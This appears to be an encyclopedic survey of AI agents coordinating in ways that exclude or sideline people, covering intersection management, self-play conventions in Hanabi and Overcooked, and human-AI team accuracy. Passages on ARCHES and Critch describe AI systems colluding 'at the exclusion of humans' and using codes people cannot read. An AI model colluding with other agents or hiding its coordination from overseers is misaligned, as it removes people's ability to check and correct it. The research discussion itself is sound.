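# Coordination among AI agents that excludes or sidelines people

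## What it means for AI agents to coordinate without people

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions towards a goal with little or no step-by-step instruction. Agents now deal with one another as well as with people. Driverless cars meet each other on the road, trading programs operate in the same markets, and assistants that run on language models hand each other work. Some of these systems run better with no people in them, which gives their operators a reason to remove people.

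One example is the road junction design in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008). Each driverless car contacts a program that manages the junction and books, in advance, the patch of road it needs for the moment it needs it, first come, first served. Human drivers cannot make bookings, so the design keeps traffic lights for them, but under the basic rule those lights are always red and a human driver would wait "indefinitely". Dresner and Stone did not want to strand anyone, and the same paper describes a variant whose lights do turn green. In their simulations, however, no version that admitted human drivers got delays quite as low as the version that excluded them.

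Other engineers have aimed to remove people. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies*, a 2024 paper on junctions where cars bid for priority, says the "ultimate, long-term goal" of intelligent transport systems is to take the human driver out of the control loop. *LIDSA* (2026), which describes a newer junction design, reports that many later schemes are based on the first-come-first-served rule.

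### Conventions, protocols and loops

Agents coordinate when each fits its actions to what the others do, so that the joint result is better than if each had ignored the rest. Often there are several equally good ways to do this, and the difficulty is for all of them to pick the same one. The philosopher David Lewis built his 1969 account of convention on such cases. On his account, as *Convention for One* (2026) summarises it, a convention is an arbitrary pattern of behaviour that solves a coordination problem within a group. The pattern is arbitrary in that another would have done as well, as with driving on the left or the right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes conventions as "up to us", meaning that neither human nature nor the rest of the world settles them.

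A convention helps only those who know it. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) ran a small test of this with GPT-3.5, a language model now several generations old. They trained one copy on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian rule that they pull over to the left. A third model described each road scene to the pair. The two specialised copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without the special training failed in 2 of 40. Both rules were sound, but the copies had learned different ones. Forty runs of an old model are too little evidence to estimate how often this would happen on a road, but they show that a convention can shut out machines that have not learned it, not only people.

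A protocol is more explicit, a fixed set of rules for which messages a participant may send, when, and what each message commits the sender to. At the driverless junction that Dresner and Stone (2007) describe in *Sharing the Road*, a car may not enter without a reservation, and the junction manager guarantees safe passage to a car that keeps to its reservation. Neither needs information about how the other works internally. Whoever writes a protocol decides who can take part. Hammond and colleagues also raise the possibility that agents will invent their own protocols, in which case no person would have to make that decision.

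In a machine-only system, only machines act or decide, while in a mixed system people do too. The two can behave very differently. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, expect cooperation between machines to involve more data per second, faster strategic responses and sometimes languages that people find hard to interpret. They also point to driverless cars that did well among other driverless cars but struggled with human drivers, who assert themselves in small ways, such as inching forward at a junction.

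Mixed systems give people different amounts of say. With a human in the loop, a person must act or approve before the system proceeds. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can step in. Much of this vocabulary comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch definition, under which a weapon has a human in the loop if it can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military uses of AI, adds a person "over the loop", who has strategic oversight but may have less power to intervene or less information to go on. These labels describe a person's position in the system, not how much the person changes what it does.

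### Three ways people drop out

The driver at the permanent red light has no channel to the junction manager, which accepts only booking messages that the driver cannot send. Being quicker or cleverer would not help. A private code between agents would likewise exclude anyone who could not read it. The solution is to open a channel, as Dresner and Stone did when they gave the lights a green phase.

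A person may have a working channel for intervening but no time to use it. For example, a supervisor with a stop button may see a fault only after the machines have finished acting on it. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* warns that the speed of incoming information and the urgency of decisions will often make proper intervention impossible, and that network lag adds to the human's own delay if the supervisor works remotely. The machines would have to slow down, or stop and wait at chosen points, because another screen would not give the supervisor more time.

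Some people have both the channel and the time, but their decisions no longer matter. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, tell the story of Alice, who runs a small business and writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors hire firms that tune web pages for search engines, so she lets such a firm choose her layout. When she falls behind in the rankings, she hands over the headlines too. Eventually the firm writes the posts in her name. No one shut Alice out, and she agreed to every step. A formal right of approval can lose its effect in much the same way. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that arrangements with a human in the loop can fail for reasons the human does not control, and that the law may then make a scapegoat of the person who signed off.

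People are excluded when they cannot take part at all, whether because of the rules, the agents' speed or the language the agents use. They are sidelined when they keep a formal role but no longer affect the outcome much. Speed can also sideline people, as when a supervisor has a stop button but the agents act too fast for it to be useful.

People can be absent from a decision without being worse off for it, a distinction that early writing on the subject does not always make. A passenger in one of Dresner and Stone's driverless cars, for example, decides nothing at the junction and gets home sooner.

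### Critch and Krueger's warning

Andrew Critch of Berkeley and David Krueger of the Montreal institute Mila published ARCHES in June 2020. ARCHES examines twenty-nine directions for AI research, covering how each might help human survival and what harmful side effects it might have. The concern about machine-only coordination appears in a note on the side effects of developing better mathematical models of coordination. Critch and Krueger write that methods for learning to coordinate that would let a human join as one of the agents "may be considerably safer in the long run than schemes that exclude humans". They add that the methods available at the time did not seem well suited to including people.

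They only suggest this, using the word "may", and offer no proof or experiment to support it. They give a technical reason for the second remark elsewhere in their report. Many methods train a whole team of agents centrally and only afterwards let them act separately. A human cannot be trained this way, because the training does not control the human's beliefs or habits. Any group that includes a person therefore has to learn to cooperate in a decentralised way. Critch and Krueger fear that if researchers study cooperation among machines without considering how people would fit in, the result could be "runaway economies" of AI systems that cooperate well with each other and do not need human involvement.

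They also try to specify what it would take for a person to keep a place, using an idea from game theory. Suppose two players each submit a computer program, and the programs then play a game. The programs are in *program equilibrium* if neither player, on seeing the other's program, would want to replace their own. While the more familiar Nash equilibrium concerns whether a player wants to change strategy, program equilibrium concerns whether to replace the agent altogether, which is the decision an employer faces when a machine could do a person's job.

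Now let H be a human, Q an AI system, and P a program that models how H decides. Critch and Krueger call the three a *human-compatible equilibrium* for a given game if two conditions hold:

- P and Q are in program equilibrium;
- P playing against Q predicts very well how H would play against Q.

If both hold, nobody has a reason to replace the person, at least so far as the model P is a good one.

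Such an equilibrium may not exist. The human may be too slow, or may make worse decisions than the software. People also cannot produce a record of their internal workings, as a computer can. Programs that can read each other's source code can prove in advance that the other will cooperate, and Critch showed in 2019 that this works even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by betraying the other whatever the other does. A person cannot offer such a proof, and so may earn less trust and do worse in any game that depends on it. Critch and Krueger give one example of a game with a secure place for people, which pays out only if the player is human, and they acknowledge that it is trivial. They leave open whether there are others.

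In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch considers multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. He sees some value in work that gets separately trained agents to cooperate, because it might prevent destructive conflicts between fleets of machines. But he warns that the same work could help machines cooperate or collude "at the exclusion of humans", until they replace people by cooperating better and faster.

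Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, was not persuaded that this called for a separate field of work. In a comment on Critch's post, he pointed out that AI systems that faithfully represent individual people could deal with each other in existing markets and democracies, so people's interests would still be represented even if they took no part themselves. Critch answered that making every individual more powerful does not automatically make society healthier, and could even hurry it towards a destructive outcome. He wanted systems whose benefits and fairness outsiders could check. Neither had data to support his view. Much seems to depend on whether people can still tell when their representative has gone wrong, which is harder if it works too fast or in a language they can't read.

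In 2025, Hammond and colleagues treated one part of the worry as a premise when they assumed that autonomous, adaptive systems will have an advantage over those with humans in the loop. They listed this advantage among the reasons agents will spread, but did not measure it.

### Does better cooperation help those outside it?

Dafoe and colleagues, writing in December 2020, start with the people who might lose when others cooperate. Better cooperation by definition helps the parties that cooperate, but it does not necessarily help anyone else. Their examples are mostly human: reputation systems on the dark web help criminals trust each other, bidders rig an auction, and a country that grows more united becomes a greater danger to its rivals. They also include the harm done when cooperation undermines useful competition, which is roughly how Hammond and colleagues define collusion among AI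 agents.

An outsider in this sense can still take part in the activity. The seller at a rigged auction takes full part in the sale and loses, while the driverless car's passenger takes no part and gains. People can therefore lose when machines coordinate without them, but they don't always, and the machines' success isn't evidence of either outcome.

Dafoe and colleagues then reply to their own worry with what they call the Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial. The hypothesis is that the net effect of large and widespread gains in skill at cooperating will tend to be good for people in general. They present it as a baseline and support it with two theoretical arguments and an empirical one.

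Dafoe and colleagues' opening argument is that cooperation benefits those who cooperate by definition, while harm to outsiders arises only as a second-order effect, so the total gains should often outweigh the harm when the new cooperative skill is widespread. But nothing in the definition limits the harm to outsiders, and a second-order harm can still be large. The argument therefore depends on how widely the skill spreads. If nearly everyone belongs to some cooperating group, few people bear the harm without sharing in the gains. But if the skill goes mainly to machines and their owners, the argument gives no reason to expect the gains to exceed the harm. Dafoe and colleagues themselves say that the argument's strength depends on the social context and the kind of skill.

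Dafoe and colleagues' other theoretical argument concerns coercion, because much of what helps an agent cooperate also helps it threaten and deceive. They compare this to chess, where the balance between two players hardly changes if both train. Mutual gains in coercive skill should likewise largely cancel out, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They think this holds best for coercion that merely transfers wealth, though they believe deterrence often offsets gains in destructive coercion too, citing nuclear weapons. The argument assumes that both sides improve, since a player who trains alone wins. They also say that it is in one's interest to help others become better cooperators, which is true when one needs those others as partners. An agent with plenty of capable machine partners, or the firm that runs it, has much less reason to help a slow human cooperate better.

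Dafoe and colleagues draw their evidence from history. Single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms, individuals to colonies, and tribes to cities and then states, and at each stage the larger cooperative structure seems to have done better than smaller parasitic or rival ones. They infer that greater cooperative ability will plausibly favour larger and more inclusive arrangements. This is the weakest of the three arguments on the question of who gains, because it assumes that the parts share in what the whole achieves, while the historical evidence is mainly that the wholes survived. Elsewhere in the same paper, they note that competition between groups plausibly drove these transitions, which would mean that some groups lost, and that multicellular life required restraint from single cells. A person might reasonably want to know, before joining a larger arrangement, whether they would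 have rights within it or be subordinated to it as a cell is to an organism.

The hypothesis of Dafoe and colleagues is therefore compatible with the warning in ARCHES. Critch and Krueger fear that machines will get better at cooperating mostly with each other, while Dafoe and colleagues defend only gains in cooperative skill that spread widely. Dafoe and colleagues leave open whether the benefits depend on how power and cooperative skill are distributed.

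## How agents trained together form conventions people cannot follow

The two rules that clashed in Hammond and colleagues' emergency-vehicle test were human ones. Agents also develop their own conventions, and self-play, the most common way to train a cooperative team, encourages this. In self-play, an agent learns by practising with copies of itself, so what it learns has to work with those copies but is never tested with anyone else.

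### What self-play rewards

A policy, written π, is the rule that gives an agent's action in every situation. J(π1, π2) is the average score of a team in which one player follows π1 and the other follows π2. Self-play looks for the policy with the highest J(π, π), which is its score with a copy of itself. Cross-play measures J(π1, π2) for policies from separate training runs, which often differ only in their random starting point. Zero-shot coordination is the ability to do well with a partner the agent has never met, without practising together first.

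A private convention builds up gradually. Early in training, the agents act almost at random. Suppose that in a card game one copy happens to hint "red", its partner happens to play its newest card, and the team scores. The training algorithm then makes both moves slightly more likely. As red hints coincide more often with a playable newest card, playing that card in response scores better, and as the response becomes more reliable, giving the hint scores better too. After many games the pair has a fixed code. If the first success had involved "yellow" or the oldest card, training would have fixed that code instead, with exactly the same J(π, π). An established code is hard to change because a copy that abandons its half alone loses points.

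*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) mentions agents for the card game Hanabi that hinted red or yellow to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, a convention that no person would immediately understand.

Self-play became known for its success in chess, Go and poker, where private codes are no handicap. Carroll and colleagues use two small examples to show why an agent that assumes perfect play is safe when an opponent falls short of it but not when a partner does. In a competitive game, the agent prepares for its opponent's best reply, which would give it 3 points. The human opponent blunders, and the agent gets 7. In a cooperative game, the agent tries for 8 points, which it can get only if its partner makes the right move. The human makes the other move, and the team gets 1, the worst possible result.

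### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a one-move game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking, and they earn a point only if they pull the same one. When the levers are identical, the strangers can only guess, and they match one time in ten. In a second version, one of the levers is worth 0.9 points instead of 1.

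Under self-play, a pair that settles on any of the nine levers worth 1.0 scores 1.0, and a pair that settles on the odd lever scores 0.9. Training therefore leads every pair to one of the nine, but different pairs end up at different levers. Two agents from separate runs match with probability 1/9, so their average cross-play score is about 0.11. If both had pulled the odd lever, they would have scored 0.9, about eight times as much. Hu and colleagues ran the training 30 times and, as expected, self-play agents scored the full point with their own partners but failed with agents from other runs.

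Two people in a room with ten levers might do better than this, because they could both choose the one by the door. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious choices focal points. They depend on background the players share, which Hu and colleagues deliberately leave out. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tests language-model agents on lever games and also removes this shared background, by shuffling the lever numbers separately for each player.

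Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, changes what the training rewards. Let φ be a relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged, such as swapping two full-price levers. Other-play maximises the average of J(π, φ(π)) over all such relabellings, so the agent must do well with partners that have broken the ties differently. In practice each agent trains on its own shuffled version of the game, and a code that relies on arbitrary labels stops paying. In the lever game, an agent that pulls the odd lever with probability p and otherwise pulls one of the other nine now earns

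0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

on average. This is 0.11 when p is 0 and 0.9 when p is 1, and no value in between does better than 0.9. The agent learns to pull the odd lever, giving up a tenth of a point with its own copy in order to match a stranger every time.

### A private code in Hanabi

Hanabi players can see everyone's cards except their own. They use a limited number of hints to tell each other the colours and numbers of their cards, and together they try to build five coloured stacks in order, for a maximum of 25 points. Since hints are scarce, good players use them to convey more than the colour or number stated, so the game depends heavily on conventions.

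Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with a leading self-play method of the time, varying the size of the network and the random start. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 with each other's partners. In one mismatched pair, an agent gave a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

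Other-play, applied by shuffling the five colours, raised the cross-play score to 15.32 and left the score with the usual partner almost unchanged. A simpler change, which required the agents to also predict whether each of their own cards was playable, raised the cross-play score to 17.65 by itself, presumably because it tied their play more closely to facts about the cards. The two changes together raised it to 22.07.

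Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with a self-play bot and one with an other-play bot. They averaged 9.15 points with the self-play bot and 15.75 with the other-play bot. They lost all their lives in 85% of games with the self-play bot, compared with 45% with the other-play bot. The study was small and had no human pairs for comparison, but the other-play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three.

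The self-play bot in this test coordinated fairly well with other machines, scoring 20.99 with agents from other runs of its own training method, but it scored less than half that with people. An agent can therefore play well with separately trained agents of its own kind and still share few conventions with humans. Hu and colleagues treat a good cross-play score as necessary for playing well with people, and their results show that it isn't sufficient.

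### Real people in the kitchen

Carroll and colleagues had tested self-play agents with human partners a year earlier, in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks have 400 time steps to serve as many soups as they can. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for it to cook, and serve it for 20 points. Most of the five kitchens were designed to make the cooks get in each other's way or to force them to divide the work.

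For each kitchen, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people. They used half of the recordings to train a program that imitates human play, and then trained an agent to cook alongside that program. They used the other half to train a second imitation program, which they kept back as a test partner. Self-play agents scored very well with themselves but far worse with the test partner, where they struggled even to match the first imitation program's score. The agent trained alongside the first program did much better with the test partner.

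The next test used 60 people recruited online, each paired with a single type of agent. The agent with the human model beat the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly tied with the best of them in the other two. Its lead across all five was statistically significant (p = 0.01), and in some kitchens it and a person did better than two people together. But Carroll and colleagues had excluded games in which people mostly got in the agent's way to see what would happen. With those games included, the lead narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

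The gap was smaller than in simulation, probably because real people adapt and the simulated ones did not. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually went round in only one direction, and they kept colliding with the human until the human gave way. In a cramped kitchen, people learned to keep clear of the one route the agent used to deliver soup. A pair can therefore get a decent joint score even when the person did all the adapting. This is a mild form of sidelining, in which the human still cooks but has to fit their movements to the agent's habit.

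### Unfamiliar situations and incompatible codes

Agents may fail with unfamiliar partners because their training was too narrow, even when they have no conflicting conventions. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, each of which can light two bulbs. Whichever button she presses, an odd-numbered bulb always means one animal and an even-numbered bulb the other. Bob has to name the animal, and he could always get it right by checking whether the lit bulb is odd or even. But a Bob trained by self-play fails with a new Alice because his training partner only used certain buttons, so he never saw the other bulbs lit.

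To find out how much of the Overcooked gap was of this kind, Gessler and colleagues trained ten self-play agents in the usual way and ten more that began their practice games from a wider range of positions. They collected these positions by pairing different agents and saving every tenth state of play. Each agent still trained only with copies of itself, so different agents had no chance to agree on a convention.

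The table gives the average scores for three of Carroll and colleagues' kitchens, then for three of Gessler and colleagues' new ones. "Stranger" means an agent from a separate training run.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, own partner | Ordinary self-play, stranger | Wider practice, own partner | Wider practice, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
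| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 | −55 | 156 | −17 |
| Test Time Wide | 194 | −30 | 137 | −12 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 |

In the original kitchens, wider practice removed much of the gap with strangers, and the two that the table leaves out had hardly any gap to begin with. This weakens the Overcooked evidence for private codes. Carroll and colleagues had considered the possibility but thought it unlikely.

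The new kitchens were designed to require communication. Only one cook can see which recipe is wanted, and teams lose points for serving the wrong dish. Self-play pairs signalled the recipe with actions such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter. A stranger doesn't know the signal, so mismatched teams stalled or kept serving the wrong dish. Wider practice helped a good deal in one of the three kitchens in the table, but strangers still lost points on average in the other two.

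One design also has a button that shows the recipe to both cooks for a small fee. Like the 0.9 lever, the button works with any partner at a small loss, which a pair with a private signal can avoid. Other designs have no button, and the cooks must work out a code during the game from whatever they see each other do or deliver. No fixed policy can solve the harder versions, because the right signal depends on the partner.

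### Training for partners not yet met

Other-play needs a list of the relabellings that leave a game unchanged. Such a list is easy to make for levers and card colours, but Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, note that finding one for an arbitrary environment is computationally hard. Even with a complete list, other-play can fail to choose between incompatible plans. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a lever game with two rounds. Players who match in the first round can either both repeat their choice or both switch, and other-play rates the two plans as equally good. If one player repeats and the other switches, they always fail to match in the second round.

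Cui and colleagues use k-level reasoning instead. A level-one agent learns the best response to a partner that plays at random, a level-two agent learns the best response to level one, and so on. Since no agent trains with a copy of itself, a private code is less likely to develop. Hu and colleagues had tried the same idea but never got a cross-play score above 2.5 in Hanabi. Cui and colleagues made the method competitive by training all the levels at the same time.

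Off-belief learning also starts from a partner without conventions. Each agent interprets its partner's past moves as if a simpler player with no private code had made them, so from a hint about a red card it learns only that the card is red. Later rounds of training can add more elaborate meanings, and separate runs tend to develop the same meanings because they start from the same place.

Another family of methods prepares an agent for partners' odd habits by exposing it to as many of them as possible. Fictitious co-play trains a collection of self-play agents, keeps earlier versions of them to stand in for less skilled players, and then trains a new agent to work with all of them. It is hard to get partners that differ in useful ways. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this by picking a state of the game, such as a cook standing on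 a certain square, and penalising partners for coming near it. The partners have to find another way to do the job. The main agent, which never learns which states carry penalties, practises with these partners and with copies of itself. The method gradually stops penalising states that the task requires.

Kang and colleagues got their clearest result in a grid where four agents must each reach a different goal. The goals can be divided among the agents in 24 ways, so agents that haven't trained together easily clash. Agents trained by self-play scored 990 with their training partners but only 77 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with state blocking scored 982 and 957.

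Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) vary the kitchen as well as the partner in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They first train a group of self-play agents in a large range of computer-generated kitchens. The main agent then learns to cook with this group, including early and half-trained versions of its members. It also learns to predict the next state of the game, which it can't do well without anticipating its partner's next move. The self-play agents still formed habits of their own despite the variety of kitchens. In the ring-shaped kitchen, some preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise.

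These repairs can reduce an agent's score with its own partner. In the kitchen with the recipe button, called Grounded Coordination Simple in the table, Gessler and colleagues found that other-play raised the score with strangers from −55 to 4 but lowered the score with the usual partner from 154 to 122. A firm that owns every agent in a system would be accepting a lower score in exchange for an ability it never uses. But in two of the old kitchens, agents trained with state blocking scored better than those trained with ordinary self-play, both with strangers and with their own partners.

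### How much of the gap with people remains

The most precise figures come from Hanabi games played with imitations of people. For the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained stand-ins for human players on more than 100,000 two-player games from an online Hanabi site. They then refined the stand-ins through self-play, with a penalty for departing from human habits. Two stand-ins playing together average 22.76 points, which serves as an upper benchmark.

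An ordinary self-play agent averaged 10.16 with the stand-ins, and an other-play agent averaged 13.91. Off-belief learning, which uses no human data, reached 21.04, closing about 86% of the gap between self-play and the ceiling. An agent trained with an imitation built from a small public sample of human games scored 19.41. With the full dataset, the same approach scored 22.59, about the same as the stand-ins themselves. The language model DeepSeek-R1 scored 5.43, or 9.91 when its prompt explained the players' conventions, but it dates from early 2025 and played only 100 games.

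These results suggest that most of the convention problem in two-player Hanabi can be solved, at least with partners like these stand-ins. The stand-ins learned from enthusiasts who follow a published set of conventions, and Dizdarević and colleagues leave testing with live people to future work. Human data is also harder to get outside a popular online game.

In a 2026 study, Kang and colleagues had 40 people play one-minute games with seven types of agent in all five of the old Overcooked kitchens, without telling them which type they had. Teams with a self-play agent delivered 1.2 soups per game, compared with 2.9 for teams with a state-blocking agent and 2.6 for the next best method. Teams with a state-blocking agent also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the best ratings for smooth teamwork.

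Zhang and colleagues recruited 73 participants, assigned each to one of two kitchens, and had them play with six types of agent. The agent trained with their method scored significantly higher than the other five, although it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the others had. Participants also found it more adaptable and less frustrating. But the study included no ordinary self-play agent and no pairs of people playing together, so it ranks the methods without measuring how much of the original gap remains.

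Training agents for unfamiliar partners clearly helps the people who play with them, and the gain over plain self-play can be large, but it is harder to say how much of the problem remains. Kang and colleagues found that teams with a person generally scored lower than teams of machines, which they attributed to differences in participants' experience with the game, so part of the shortfall may have nothing to do with conventions. Neither study ran two people together under the same conditions, which would help to separate a person's unfamiliarity with the game from a mismatch with the agent. Both studies also used the kitchens where, according to Gessler and colleagues, conventions matter least. None of these studies tested people in the new kitchens, where agents trained by every method still did far worse with strangers than self-play agents did with their own partners.

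### When the code is open to everyone

Machine pairs can do better than pairs that include people even when everyone understands the messages. In *Cooperating with Machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017) studied repeated games in which the players' interests partly conflict, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their program, S#, chooses among ready-made strategies based on the results so far and its partner's proposals. It can also send messages from a fixed menu of 19, including threats, praise and proposals. People can understand these messages because each one describes the strategy S# is actually following.

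In the final study, 66 people played three games with each other or with S#, without knowing which. Pairs of people and pairs of a person and S# both seldom settled into cooperation without messages. The rate of mutual cooperation doubled in both kinds of pair when players could send them. Many participants could not tell S# from a person, and S# worked about as well with people as people did with each other.

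Two copies of S# still cooperated substantially more than two people did. Crandall and colleagues attribute the difference to the people, many of whom broke off cooperation after it was established, which almost always lost them points. A sizable share also failed to do what they had said they would. S# rarely broke off established cooperation or departed from what it had said it would do. The researchers estimate that human pairs would have done nearly as well as machine pairs if everyone had kept cooperating once cooperation was established and had kept their word.

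Retraining the agent to use messages people understand won't remove this kind of advantage, because it was already using them. The three games are simple, and choosing from a menu of fixed messages is very different from ordinary conversation. People in mixed pairs were no worse off than people paired with each other, but an operator who wanted only the most cooperation would still have chosen two machines.

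## When a human participant makes the joint result slower or less accurate

People in the games with S# lowered the joint score by abandoning cooperation that was working. People can also lower a joint score while trying to help, as when a person and an AI system judge the same case and the person has the final say. Waiting for that person also takes time. Researchers have measured the effect on accuracy in hundreds of experiments. Most of what matters about the delay can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

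### Teams compared with their better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured how well a task was done by people alone, by an AI system alone, and by the two together. People did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone.

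Vaccaro and colleagues express these differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. It includes a small correction for overestimation in small samples. Because g has no units, researchers can use it to combine results on accuracy, errors and quality from different experiments. On a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 is a shortfall of 2.3 points.

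On average, human-AI combinations performed better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people were better at the task than the AI (g = +0.46), but fell well short of the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One group of researchers in the pool tested people on two tasks, using the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either managed alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI, but this is a hypothesis, and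 the results varied widely for reasons they could not fully explain.

These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they predate current models by years. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (g = +0.53) and worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from 171 results in 54 experiments, and leaving out eight outliers shrinks it to −0.20. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with only small checks by the researchers. The update includes only peer-reviewed studies, so it also lags behind the newest models.

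The gain where people are stronger looks less secure after the update, because the newer combinations did not beat people alone by a wide margin in those cases. The loss where the AI is stronger matters more as models improve, and it also appears in individual studies of language models. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

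### How a person subtracts value

Suppose an AI system gets 90 of 100 cases right and a person gets 80. Both are right on 74 cases, only the AI on 16, only the person on 6, and neither on 4. If the person keeps any answer they both give, the team's score depends on how the person resolves the 22 disagreements. A person who sides with the AI in three-quarters of them, but can't tell which of the two is right, will on average correct 1.5 of the AI's errors and replace 4 of its correct answers with wrong ones. The team then gets 87.5 cases right, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone.

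Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, make this kind of bookkeeping general by sorting cases according to whether the person, the AI and the final decision were right. As long as the final decision follows any answer the two share, a team beats both members only if two things hold:

- the person corrects more of the AI's errors than they spoil of its correct answers;
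- the AI leads the person to correct more errors than it introduces.

The first condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. In the example, the person must overrule the AI about 2.7 times as often when it is wrong as when it is right. If the AI gets 96 cases right and the person can correct only two of its four errors, that ratio rises to 9. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found a "dominance trap", in which a large AI advantage can discourage people from correcting the AI at all.

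Many people overrule the AI too often. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered alone, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, yet they gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

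Workers paired with GPT-4o were 85.1% accurate, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, they went with its answer 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that chose the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements and was 87.7% accurate. Workers who judged better when to trust GPT-4o would therefore have recovered most of the lost accuracy, but they still would not have improved on GPT-4o alone.

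With a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, the workers scored 79.5% and the model alone scored 78.7%, a statistical tie. Here the simulated rule did worse than the workers, who could read and judge the AI's reasoning, while the rule used only two numbers.

People may also resist some kinds of answer more than others. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to distinguish true from false accounts of accidents, operations and missed deadlines. Participants saw verdicts from a made-up AI lie detector whose accuracy the researchers had set. The researchers scored detection from 0.5 for guesswork to 1 for perfect separation. The better version of the detector scored 0.90 by itself, but people who saw its verdicts scored only 0.76. They disagreed with it most when it was confident that someone had lied. Some overrated their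 own skill at spotting lies, and the researchers think the social consequences of accusing someone also played a part.

### Shared evidence and shared mistakes

People can also rely on an AI too much by treating its agreement as independent confirmation. Suppose a worker and an AI both draw on the same misleading textbook passage and reach the same wrong answer. The worker grows more confident because the AI agrees, although both answers came from one source. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models the loss from this mistake, called correlation neglect, as double-counting. Someone can double-count an AI's evidence and still give the AI too little weight. Margondai and colleagues describe a radiology study in which AI predictions brought no average improvement because the radiologists did both.

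Kong and colleagues work out when each party does best. In their model, the overlap λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. The capabilities τH and τA measure how much evidence the person and the AI have. A party with capability τ is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a person who fully trusts the AI and ignores the overlap:

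- the person alone does best if τA < (2λ − 1)τH;
- the AI alone does best if τA > τH(1 + √(1 + 8λ)) / (4λ);
- the team does best in between.

The table applies these formulas to a person who is right 76% of the time alone.

| Overlap | Person alone does best if AI accuracy is | Team does best if AI accuracy is | AI alone does best if its accuracy is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | never | below 86% | above 86% |
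| 50% | never | below 82% | above 82% |
| 90% | below 74% | 74% to 77% | above 77% |
| 100% | below 76% | never (all tie at 76%) | above 76% |

When the AI is weak and mostly repeats what the person already knows, the person does best alone, because counting the same evidence twice does more harm than the AI's new evidence does good. The team does best when the AI brings enough new evidence but is not too far ahead of the person. If the AI is too far ahead, the person adds mostly noise, and the AI does better alone.

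Even without any overlap, a person who gives the AI too little weight can make the team less accurate than the AI alone. If the person in the table gave the AI a quarter of its proper weight, any AI more than 84% accurate would do better alone than the team. But low trust also limits the harm from a weak AI that repeats what the person knows.

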